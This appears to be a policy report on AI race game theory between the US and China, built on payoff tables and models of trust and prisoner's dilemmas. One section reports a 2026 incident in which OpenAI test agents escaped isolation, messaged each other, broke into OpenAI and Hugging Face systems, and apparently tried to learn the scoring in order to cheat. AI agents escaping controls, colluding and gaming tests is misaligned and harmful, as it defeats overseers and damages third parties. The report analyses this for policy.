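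Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of the researchers surveyed were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. This does not contradict Grace and colleagues, since someone can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

An official needs to know the chance that a particular government project loses control during a race, and none of these figures quite measures that. The researchers answered questions about AI in general, and Grace and colleagues warn that AI experts are not necessarily good forecasters. If Katzke and Futerman are right that racing leaves less time for safety, the same expert should put the risk higher for a crash program than for AI as a whole, but nobody has measured how much higher it is.

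### A small loss of control in 2026

An incident in July 2026 gave officials some direct evidence about loss of control. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of the company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during tests of their hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", took more than a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

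METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 AI agents that were meant to work in isolation but found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, some after recognizing that it was outside their task. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The investigators had six days on site, and OpenAI set the scope and could redact unpublished information. They also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading.

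The incident falls well short of what strategists fear. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining it, and OpenAI did regain it. The models also had fewer safeguards than the company's public products. Still, an official who put the risk at 2%, believing engineers could simply isolate a dangerous system, should now be less confident, because these agents were far from superintelligent and still escaped from one of the world's leading AI developers.

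OpenAI responded by quarantining the model mainly responsible and delaying its most advanced training runs. A government that believed its rival was weeks behind would find such a delay much harder to accept.

### The danger from the people in charge

Even a superintelligence that did exactly as it was told could endanger the country that built it. The few people in charge of it might be a company head, a project leader or part of the national security establishment. Katzke and Futerman argue that those people would gain the same decisive advantage at home that the country gained abroad, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed.

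Aschenbrenner fears that a Chinese dictator could use obedient robots to make revolt impossible. His fear supports this argument, because the robots would be just as useful to an American president who refused to leave office. Today, anyone plotting to seize power needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse an unlawful order. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions, just as a soldier's duty to the constitution overrides an unlawful order.

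That remedy conflicts with keeping control. A system that refuses some orders has to judge which ones are lawful, and its makers may be unable to correct it if it judges badly. But a system that obeys every order can be used in a coup. Engineers and lawyers might find a good compromise, but they would need time and public debate. Katzke and Futerman expect a race to allow neither, because the project would have to be fast and secret.

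This danger can also reverse the choice in their example. Suppose that if the United States keeps control of its system, there is a 12% chance that those in charge seize power, and that officials consider this as bad as Chinese dominance. Building now then carries a total risk of almost 21%, slightly worse than the 20% risk of holding back. The 12% figure is invented, and no survey has a good replacement for it. Grace and colleagues did find that 73% of respondents thought authoritarian rulers' use of AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern.

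A purely self-interested state has a less clear reason to worry about concentrated power than about loss of control. A coup would leave the United States independent and extremely powerful, which is all a strict realist wants. Katzke and Futerman respond by appealing to the stated goals of those who favor racing. If the reason to beat China is to protect liberal democracy, a victory that is likely to end it defeats the purpose. Someone who cares only about American power can reject this argument and still accept the one about loss of control.

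The argument also depends on who makes the decision. Members of Congress, judges and generals outside the project could all lose power. A president who expects to command the system may want the power it would give him at home, or may trust himself not to abuse it. Chinese leaders have no liberal democracy to protect, but they could lose their own positions. An autocrat who puts a subordinate in charge of such a project gives that subordinate the means to replace him, and he may find that threat easier to imagine than a machine that cannot be switched off.

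## Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

The risks of war, a runaway AI system and tyranny at home may make a race worse than mutual restraint, but a state could still want to race while its rivals hold back. Katzke and Futerman use game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to argue that it would not.

### The two games

The trust dilemma comes from a story by Rousseau, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies to states. A group of hunters can trap a stag only if everyone stays at his post. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets to eat it, but the others go hungry. Each hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so no one has a reason to leave unless he fears that someone else will.

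Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence the same way and give each outcome a number, higher being better. In this version of their table, the American payoff comes first in each pair.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States' best choice depends on what China does. If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back.

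Katzke and Futerman's payoff table reverses the usual order of the numbers in the two cells where only one state races. By convention, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff. Read that way, the table would give 2 to a state that restrained itself alone, more than the 1 it would get if both raced. Restraint would then be best whatever the rival did, and trust would not matter. The table fits their argument only if the first number is the column player's payoff.

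Changing one payoff produces a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose racing alone is worth 12 instead of 2:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China each now do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 10 each. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the mathematicians who devised it at RAND in 1950. The name comes from a story about two suspects who are questioned separately. Each does better by betraying the other, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

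Game theorists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. Such an outcome is stable but not necessarily good. The prisoner's dilemma has one Nash equilibrium, in which both players race, while the trust dilemma has that one and a second in which both hold back. Even if Katzke and Futerman are right that the race is a trust dilemma, two states could still end up racing, and neither could improve its position by stopping alone.

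### Would a state want to race alone?

Katzke and Futerman argue that if building superintelligence carries any appreciable risk of war, loss of control or political upheaval, each state would rather that neither built it than build it alone. Even a mild preference of this kind, they argue, is enough to make the race a trust dilemma. On their realist assumptions, a state that is already safe under an agreement would gain no further safety by dominating its rival, but would take on the dangers of building superintelligence.

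People who argue for racing often leave mutual restraint out of the comparison. Jervis found an example in a 1903 British army memo about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned that neither might build. Kuiken's remark that he would rather see AGI in American hands than in Chinese ones also leaves out the possibility that neither country builds it.

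*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely disaster must be for a state to prefer a mutual pause to racing alone. In its model, a state that races alone either wins, or loses control and brings disaster on everyone. The chance of disaster must exceed 10% if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

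The post replies to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that deterrence cannot work here unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but Ash thinks that building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that held back could not retaliate. The post answers that how bad it would be to lose doesn't affect which game the two sides are playing. This is correct because the game depends on how racing alone compares with mutual restraint. But the worse losing would be, the more a state must trust its rival before it can safely hold back.

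Abraham and colleagues find that the race could be either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk, so restraint means a mutual slowdown rather than a moratorium. Suppose that accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 80%, and that finishing first is worth 80 points more than finishing second. Accelerating then gains the country 24 points on average. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the added danger lowers its expected payoff by less than 24 points, and a trust dilemma if the reduction is larger.

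Katzke and Futerman's premises are consistent with either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, because the dangers of a race make accelerating less attractive while a decisive military advantage makes finishing first more valuable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that either game is possible when one state is ahead of the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. We can't tell from these models which game the United States and China are in, since that depends on what their leaders value and fear.

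One good reason to doubt that the race is a trust dilemma is that an agreement may not last. Jervis points out that leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind their successors, who may want something different. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of disaster if they build superintelligence alone, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, and a 15% chance that an agreement will eventually collapse and leave them at China's mercy. A state that wants only to survive would then rather build alone. If China reasons the same way, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma even though neither wants to dominate the other. Adding the risk of war to the 10% could make it a trust dilemma again, but a small change in either figure is enough to turn one dilemma into the other.

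Readers who replied to Katzke and Futerman's paper raised the other doubt, that a state or its leaders might still prefer to win alone even if mutual restraint is best for the citizens of both countries. A president might want the power for himself, and companies that expect to profit from the race will lobby for it. Katzke and Futerman can answer that such a state is not the defensive, survival-minded one that advocates of racing describe. That is a fair reply to those advocates, but a government still has to deal with leaders who may want to win alone.

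Players can sometimes cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect to play it repeatedly, because each can punish cheating in later rounds. A race to superintelligence may offer no later round in which to punish the winner. Abraham and colleagues account for this by modeling countries that invest repeatedly until AGI arrives at an unpredictable time. Cooperation is then easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. Both conditions weaken as AGI gets closer, at least if each government can see that it is close.

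### How confident a state must be

In a trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will. The level it needs follows from the four payoffs:

- *a* if both restrain themselves
- *b* if it races alone
- *c* if both race
- *d* if it restrains itself alone

Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Holding back is worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*d* on average, and racing is worth *pb* + (1 − *p*)*c*. As long as *a* is greater than *b*, holding back is better when

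*p* > (*c* − *d*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)).

Here *a* − *b* is what a state loses by racing against a rival that holds back, and *c* − *d* is what it loses by holding back against a rival that races. The worse the second mistake is compared with the first, the more confident the state must be that its rival will hold back. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, the required confidence is 1/9, or about 11%, so the United States should hold back even if it is 85% sure that China is cheating.

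Katzke and Futerman do not calculate this figure or try other payoffs. This report adds the other rows below, each of which changes one number in their example.

| Case | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's numbers | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | about 11% |
| Restraining alone is disastrous | 10 | 2 | 1 | −50 | about 86% |
| Racing alone is almost as good as mutual restraint | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
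| Racing alone is better than mutual restraint | 10 | 12 | 1 | 0 | none is enough |

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would be so much worse than mutual restraint that states could cooperate even if verification were "far from perfect." But the gap between those two outcomes is 9 points in every row of the table, while the confidence a state needs to cooperate ranges from 11% to more than any state could have. A terrible race is therefore not enough to make trust easy, because the confidence needed depends just as much on the two mixed outcomes, in which only one state races.

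Katzke and Futerman hold that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. A state that restrains itself while its rival builds superintelligence ends up in that position. In the second row of their table, this is the worst outcome, but only one point worse than a mutual race.

That narrow difference can be right, but only if racing is extremely dangerous. If safety is worth 10 and disaster 0, whether the disaster is domination by the rival or a catastrophe the state causes itself, and a state that races alone has an 80% chance of disaster, then racing alone is worth 2. If two equal states race, each has an even chance of finishing second and being dominated, so a mutual race is worth half that, or 1. Restraining alone is worth 0, and these values match Katzke and Futerman's exactly.

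Yet their own example of an American project puts the chance of losing control at 10%. If that is the only danger, racing alone is worth 9, a mutual race is worth 4.5, and the confidence needed rises to about 82%. Katzke and Futerman would add the risks of war and of a coup. If these bring the total danger to 40%, the confidence needed falls to about 43%. So verification could be far from perfect if racing is likely to end in disaster. Someone who thinks the danger is real but modest needs much better evidence, even if they accept every premise about how states behave.

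The same problem limits the result in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. When a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and its chance is exactly 10%, racing alone and mutual restraint are equally good, so an agreement isn't worthwhile unless a state is completely certain that its rival will hold back. If the chance of disaster is 20%, the post's model implies that a state needs to be about 44% sure of this. Making defeat five times as bad, as Ash might, raises that to about 71%, though the game is still a trust dilemma.

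How good verification must be to give a government 82% confidence that its rival is complying depends on how much the two states trusted each other beforehand, so inspectors need not catch exactly 82% of secret projects. Suppose inspectors who would find four in five secret projects find nothing. A government that was 50% confident before the inspection would now be about 83% confident, which is just enough. If it had started at 30%, it would now be about 68% confident and should still race.

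### Where trust between states comes from

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. He imagined a hunter who will starve if he does not eat that day. This hunter may well chase the rabbit even if he prefers stag and trusts his companions, because he would die if he were wrong about them. A well-fed hunter can wait and see, and states that can survive being cheated likewise need not act on the first ambiguous sign of danger.

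Jervis's example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The two sides could have agreed on how likely the Soviet Union was to build the bomb and still disagreed about the program. Anyone who believes that superintelligence is decisive is in the position of the starving hunter, and would need to be very confident that China would hold back before agreeing to do the same. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive, the United States could hold back with much less confidence in China's restraint.

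The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, treats trust as the belief that another state would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Katzke and Futerman's table leaves out uncertainty about such preferences, because it gives both players the same known payoffs. American officials do not know whether Chinese leaders see a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that China prefers mutual restraint, and a 90% chance that it would hold back if it did. If China would certainly race without that preference, their overall confidence that it will hold back is 72%, which is too low in the case that requires 82%.

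In a trust dilemma, a rational state races if it expects its rival to race, so each state has to believe that the other is rational, prefers mutual restraint and expects restraint in return. Katzke and Futerman are therefore too optimistic in suggesting that two states could build trust largely by showing each other that they are rational. Jervis notes that a hunter in a stag hunt who voices doubts about his companions makes them more likely to leave, which gives him more reason to leave too.

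A state might also try to make its promise binding. Katzke and Futerman discuss commitment devices, such as a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break, but concede that no realistic one is strong enough when survival is at stake. Kydd argues that a state can reassure its rival by making a concession that a state bent on expansion would be unwilling to make. In his account, Mikhail Gorbachev reassured the United States this way in the late 1980s by taking dramatic and often unilateral steps to withdraw Soviet power from Europe.

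Gorbachev could make generous concessions because the Soviet Union kept its nuclear weapons. A state that unilaterally stopped a superintelligence project would give up what it believed was its only protection. Smaller gestures, such as delaying a single training run, would be less dangerous if the rival took advantage of them, but they would also be weaker evidence that the state wanted to cooperate, since a state that meant to race could make them too.

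It is unclear whether the United States and China have begun a full-scale race, so they may not need to rebuild trust after one. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet of the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China's public statements and behavior do not clearly suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which would be odd if it were racing. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that a race is under way takes hold. In a trust dilemma, that belief can cause a race even if it was false when American officials first adopted it.

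## How the answer changes with the size of the risk, the prize and the lead

Nobody has measured the payoffs that distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma, so a government needs to know how much its estimates can change before the advice does. Roussel and colleagues built a model that treats the danger of superintelligence, the value of getting it first and how far one state is ahead of the other as separate variables. They wanted to answer critics who think a moratorium can never be in a state's own interest. They show that it can be, but under their formulas, small changes in these variables can make racing the better choice again.

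### How the model works

Two states, a frontrunner that is ahead and a laggard that is behind, each choose once whether to pause or to race. One of them then develops superintelligence. Four quantities determine what they choose:

- *Δ*, the capability gap, combines the frontrunner's advantages in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when the states are level.
- *W*, the winner's advantage, runs from 0, when losing is as good as winning, to 1, when the loser gets nothing.
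- *C* is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- *σ* is uncertainty. The higher it is, the more often the laggard wins by luck.

A winner that paused gets a safe superintelligence. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, which hurts both states equally. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* in a catastrophe. When *W* is 1, a *C* of 1 means catastrophe is as far below defeat as victory is above it. An official who believed "better dead than Red" would set *C* at zero or lower.

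Let *s* be the chance that a state's own win would be safe, which is 1 if it paused and 0.85 if it raced, and let *r* be the same for its rival. The state's expected utility is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*].

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*Δ*/*σ*)), where exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. Precautions take time, so a state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by exp(*B*), where *B* = 0.15/*σ*.

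Roussel and colleagues then solve for the value of *C* at which a state is indifferent between pausing and racing. The cooperation threshold applies when the rival pauses, and the unilateral break threshold when the rival races. If *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, then

cooperation threshold = (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *q* − 1

unilateral break threshold = (0.85*W* / 0.15) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *q* − 1.

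A state pauses if *C* is above the threshold that applies. Because *q* differs between the frontrunner and the laggard, there are four thresholds, which lead to four outcomes.

| Outcome | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever the other does |
| Trust | Each pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races |
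| Preemption | Both race, and no other outcome is stable |

### Two equal states

Suppose neither state is ahead, *W* is 1 and *σ* is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance of finishing first to 82%. With *C* = 1, racing alone is worth 0.57, which is more than 0.5, so both states race. With *C* = 2, racing alone is worth 0.45, so each state would rather pause as long as the other does.

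The table below gives the formulas' results for this case and two variations. The last column uses the earlier rule to show how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back.

| Case | *C* | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral break threshold | Outcome | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1 | 1.59 | 8.86 | Preemption | none is enough |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 2 | 1.59 | 8.86 | Trust | about 79% |
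| *W* lowered to 0.7 | 1 | 0.81 | 5.91 | Trust | about 85% |
| *σ* raised to 0.2 | 1 | 0.76 | 2.16 | Trust | about 70% |

A somewhat smaller prize or somewhat more uncertainty would turn the race at *C* = 1 into a trust dilemma. Trust would still be difficult, because a state just above its cooperation threshold gains very little from mutual restraint and loses a lot if its rival cheats. Trust becomes easy only when the state is far above the threshold. With *C* = 5 in the original case, for example, a state would need only 20% confidence that its rival will show restraint.

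The assumed 15% risk matters as much as the other numbers. Roussel and colleagues chose it as a compromise between survey results, including the survey of AI researchers described earlier, whose median answer was 5%. The cooperation threshold for equal states rises from 1.59 to 2.16 if the risk is 10%, and to 2.93 if it is 5%. A government with *C* = 2 should therefore hold back at 15% but race at 10%. The change would be even larger if the model did not also assume that a less reckless race is slower.

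*σ* is harder to interpret. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations somebody always develops it. There, *σ* measures how poorly a lead predicts the winner. When *σ* is higher, luck matters more, so cutting corners does less to improve the chance of winning, and restraint looks better. Doubts about whether superintelligence can be built would need a separate term, and it isn't obvious whether they would favor restraint or racing.

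### What a lead does to the laggard

With *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 and *C* = 2, a frontrunner with a lead of *Δ* = 0.2 wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice. In this case, called Subversion, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, because its thresholds of −0.38 and 1.35 are both below *C*. The laggard races whatever the frontrunner does, because its thresholds of 3.56 and 16.4 are both above *C*.

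The frontrunner has little to gain by racing against a laggard that has paused. Racing would raise its chance of finishing first from 88% to 97%, but 15% of those wins would end in catastrophe. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, and it has little to lose, since it will probably be dominated if it doesn't race.

Here the frontrunner does better by pausing, even though the laggard races. Its pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, because it still wins 62% of the time and then wins safely. If *C* were 1, the frontrunner would race too. It would still prefer a mutual pause, but it knows that the laggard would not keep one. That outcome counts as Preemption, although only the laggard has prisoner's dilemma preferences.

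At *C* = 2, the trust dilemma, in which both states could pause, exists only when the lead is very small. Once the frontrunner's chance of winning passes 58%, the laggard is no longer willing to pause, so the frontrunner races too. Both race until that chance reaches about 85%, above which the frontrunner pauses alone. A laggard is willing to join a pause however far behind it is only if *C* is above about 4.2.

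Other models give different results for desperate laggards. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard is more determined to race the further behind it is, but it gains less from racing. At *Δ* = 0.5, racing raises its chance of winning from under 1% to about 3%. It races only because racing carries no penalty in the model, and even modest sanctions or a small risk of attack would deter it. The laggard to worry about is one close enough to the leader for recklessness to be worth the risk.

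*Δ* has no units, so a government that estimates its lead in months can't convert that estimate into a value of *Δ* without first judging how likely it is to win, which is much of what it wanted to know.

### A bigger prize pulls both ways

Both thresholds rise with *W*, so in this model a more valuable victory is a reason to race. Katzke and Futerman conclude nearly the opposite, because they think a race is most dangerous when the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

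The two claims are compatible because Roussel and colleagues leave war out. For equal states with *W* = 1 and *C* = 1, racing alone is worth 0.07 more than a mutual pause. If racing also carried a chance of war slightly above 7%, and the loss from war equaled the value of a safe win, the state would do better to hold back. A bigger prize therefore favors restraint only if it increases the danger of war faster than it increases the incentive to race. The danger may rise abruptly. In the earlier example of a preventive attack, China holds back until it puts the chance of a decisive American advantage above 60%.

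There is also some evidence that the fear of war makes a race worse. Root models a game between the United States and China, then adds "wonder weapons" and later preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition fiercer. A state that expects to be attacked may well want the weapon sooner, so the prospect of an attack could make the frontrunner hurry, whereas Katzke and Futerman assume it will make the frontrunner stop.

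*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models what drives competition between companies. In its model, three competing labs take 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. A common rule that served all three would stretch this to 69 months. When the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, the contest for commercial leadership accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between competing and following the common rule, averaged over the order in which the causes are removed. The rest comes from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the others. These shares partly reflect Gan's choice to set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed.

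A government's decision depends on how large its leaders believe the prize is. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which, taken literally, puts *W* at 1. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive, *W* is actually much lower, and leaders who accepted his argument would find restraint easier to justify.

### When a greater catastrophe does not deter

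In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that fears catastrophe enough always holds back, even if its rival races. That isn't true in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, where both countries suffer a loss *c* if either accelerates. A country whose rival is accelerating will suffer that loss whatever it does, so it may as well accelerate too and improve its chance of finishing first. The RAND model therefore has no equivalent of Safe Harmony, however large *c* is.

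The two models agree about when a state will join a rival in holding back. Abraham and colleagues require *c* to be greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *x* is the chance that a cautious country beats an accelerating one, and *A* and *B* are the values of finishing first and second. In the equal-states case above, racing while the rival holds back adds 32 percentage points to the chance of winning and brings a 12% chance of catastrophe. Catastrophe is worse than a safe win by 1 + *C*, so the gain and the loss balance at the cooperation threshold, *C* = 1.59.

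They disagree about pausing when a rival races. According to Roussel and colleagues, pausing still lowers the chance of catastrophe slightly, from 15% to 12%, because the state that pauses may win anyway and would then win safely. But it also cuts that state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%. Pausing is therefore worthwhile only if catastrophe is extremely bad, which is why the unilateral break threshold is as high as 8.86.

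*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) goes further, arguing that a worse catastrophe does nothing to slow the race if both states suffer it equally whoever causes it. The loss is then part of the payoff from waiting as well as the payoff from going first, so it cancels out when a state compares the two. A worse catastrophe only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which states deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. Tan attributes the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing, since they study countries deciding whether to start a race and Tan studies a race already under way.

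The cancellation is complete only if one state's restraint doesn't change the danger at all, which is a strong assumption when there are only two serious competitors. If the frontrunner stopped, a catastrophe would at least come later, giving safety researchers more time. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, but OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The delay doesn't show that governments would do the same, but it suggests that competitors sometimes react to a warning.

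Tan's remedies are to make developers liable for unsafe deployment and to share the winner's prize. Liability is hard to imagine between great powers, since no court could enforce it. Sharing the prize amounts to lowering *W*. Aschenbrenner would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits only once the United States had a clear lead. If the model is right, an earlier offer would do more to encourage restraint, provided that China believed it. China might not believe it, because nothing would hold the winner to its promise, a problem Fearon described in 1995.

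### A pause that somebody still wins

The pause that Roussel and colleagues call a moratorium ends with one state developing superintelligence safely. When *W* is 1, the other state ends up with nothing. A laggard with a 12% chance of winning would therefore be accepting an 88% chance of defeat, which explains much of its behavior. Katzke and Futerman instead have in mind an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence and both states stay secure.

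Changing what a "pause" means can reverse the recommendation, even when the states' fears stay the same. Katzke and Futerman treat domination by a rival and loss of control as equally bad, which in the terms of Roussel and colleagues means *W* = 1 and *C* = 0. Two equal states should then race, because racing alone is worth 0.69 and a mutual pause only 0.5. Suppose instead that a pause means nobody builds, and that a state concerned only with its survival values this as highly as a safe win. A mutual pause is then worth 1 and racing alone 0.85, so both states should pause.

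A lead also matters less under a lasting halt. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a mutual pause means that nobody builds, so the odds of winning a race don't affect whether a state prefers the pause to building alone. A laggard can be as content with the pause as a frontrunner. The odds still affect how much a state would suffer if its rival cheated, and therefore how confident it needs to be that its rival will comply.

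Actual proposals fall in between. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines one in which the United States and China pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. If both governments expect one side to win after 2040, the pause is closer to the one that Roussel and colleagues model, and the country that is behind would have good reason to ask what happens when it ends.

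### A lead that changes over time

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their model also choose only once. Real governments can slow down, watch each other and speed up again. Gan uses illustrative numbers to estimate how long a frontrunner that stops would stay ahead. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it gets less from them as it closes the gap. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

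These margins shrink during a mutual pause. Both states keep adding computing power, so a state that secretly resumes research can close the same gap faster. After two years of pausing, Gan's follower could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. Each state then has less time to respond to cheating and must pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, still well short of a five-year pause. An agreement could therefore stop being worthwhile even if both sides had kept to it and still believed the danger was the same.

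Repeated decisions can also help. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI capabilities get ahead of the safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When that risk is low, both companies race. When it is moderate, racing and restraint are both stable, and when it is high, racing is no longer stable.

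This contradicts Tan, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader that stops reduces the danger and can start again if its rival tries to overtake it. A laggard that catches up is also less of a problem, because it races only until the two are level, and then both slow down. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. However, a company that falls behind in their model loses some of its profit, while a government that believes in decisive advantage expects to lose its independence. Such a government would find it much harder to hold back while its rival caught up.

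### Whose estimate of the danger counts

*C* is how bad leaders believe a catastrophe would be, so it can change even if the technology doesn't. Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures; a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity; and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

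These are signs of growing concern, but none of them measures *C*, which compares a catastrophe with the value of winning. Leaders who hear that superintelligence is extremely powerful may both fear it more and want it more. The two governments may also hold different estimates. If America's *C* is 2 and China's is 1, both will race if they are otherwise equal, because China will race whatever America does and America's *C* is well below the 8.86 needed for it to pause alone.

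### Knowing how far the rival has got

Every calculation so far assumes that each state knows its position in the race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked what happens when it doesn't, and found that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team has a random level of capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the less it gave up for safety, the more likely a disaster is.

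Suppose two teams each consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Their capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and full safety sets a team back by 1 on that scale. The formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either capability, a risk of one in three if each knows only its own, and five in twelve if both capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless winner requires two weak teams. When capabilities are public, the leader skimps on safety whenever its rival is close behind, which happens more often. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when the teams are less hostile and skill counts for less. If hostility is half as great and capabilities run only from 0 to 0.5, the risk is 67% when both capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

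Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption and adds a number, *m*, for how decisive a small lead is. In its main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6. When a small lead is less decisive, states that learn they are close have less reason to cut corners, and states that learn they are far apart compete less.

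Their formula for who wins is the one Roussel and colleagues use, with *m* equal to 1/*σ*. The two values of *σ* in the table above therefore correspond to *m* values of 10 and 5, which fall on either side of the switch. The comparison is rough because the models treat safety differently, but it suggests that the modest change in uncertainty that turned a race into a trust dilemma could also determine whether openness makes a race safer.

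Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check this, believed it was far behind and rapidly built more missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that buildup. With Sputnik, also launched in 1957, accurate information had the opposite effect. The launch showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite program he had neglected. The cases fit the theory well but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one to illustrate each combination of a large or small gap and public or private knowledge.

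Both papers are about states that are already competing, whereas a state considering an agreement needs information to tell whether its rival has started competing again. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their latest systems for a while, because a cheat can build up a larger lead before anyone responds. Two closely matched states therefore cannot keep an agreement without watching each other's progress, but if the agreement failed, each would know exactly how close the other was.

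## Whether a state can see what its rival is building

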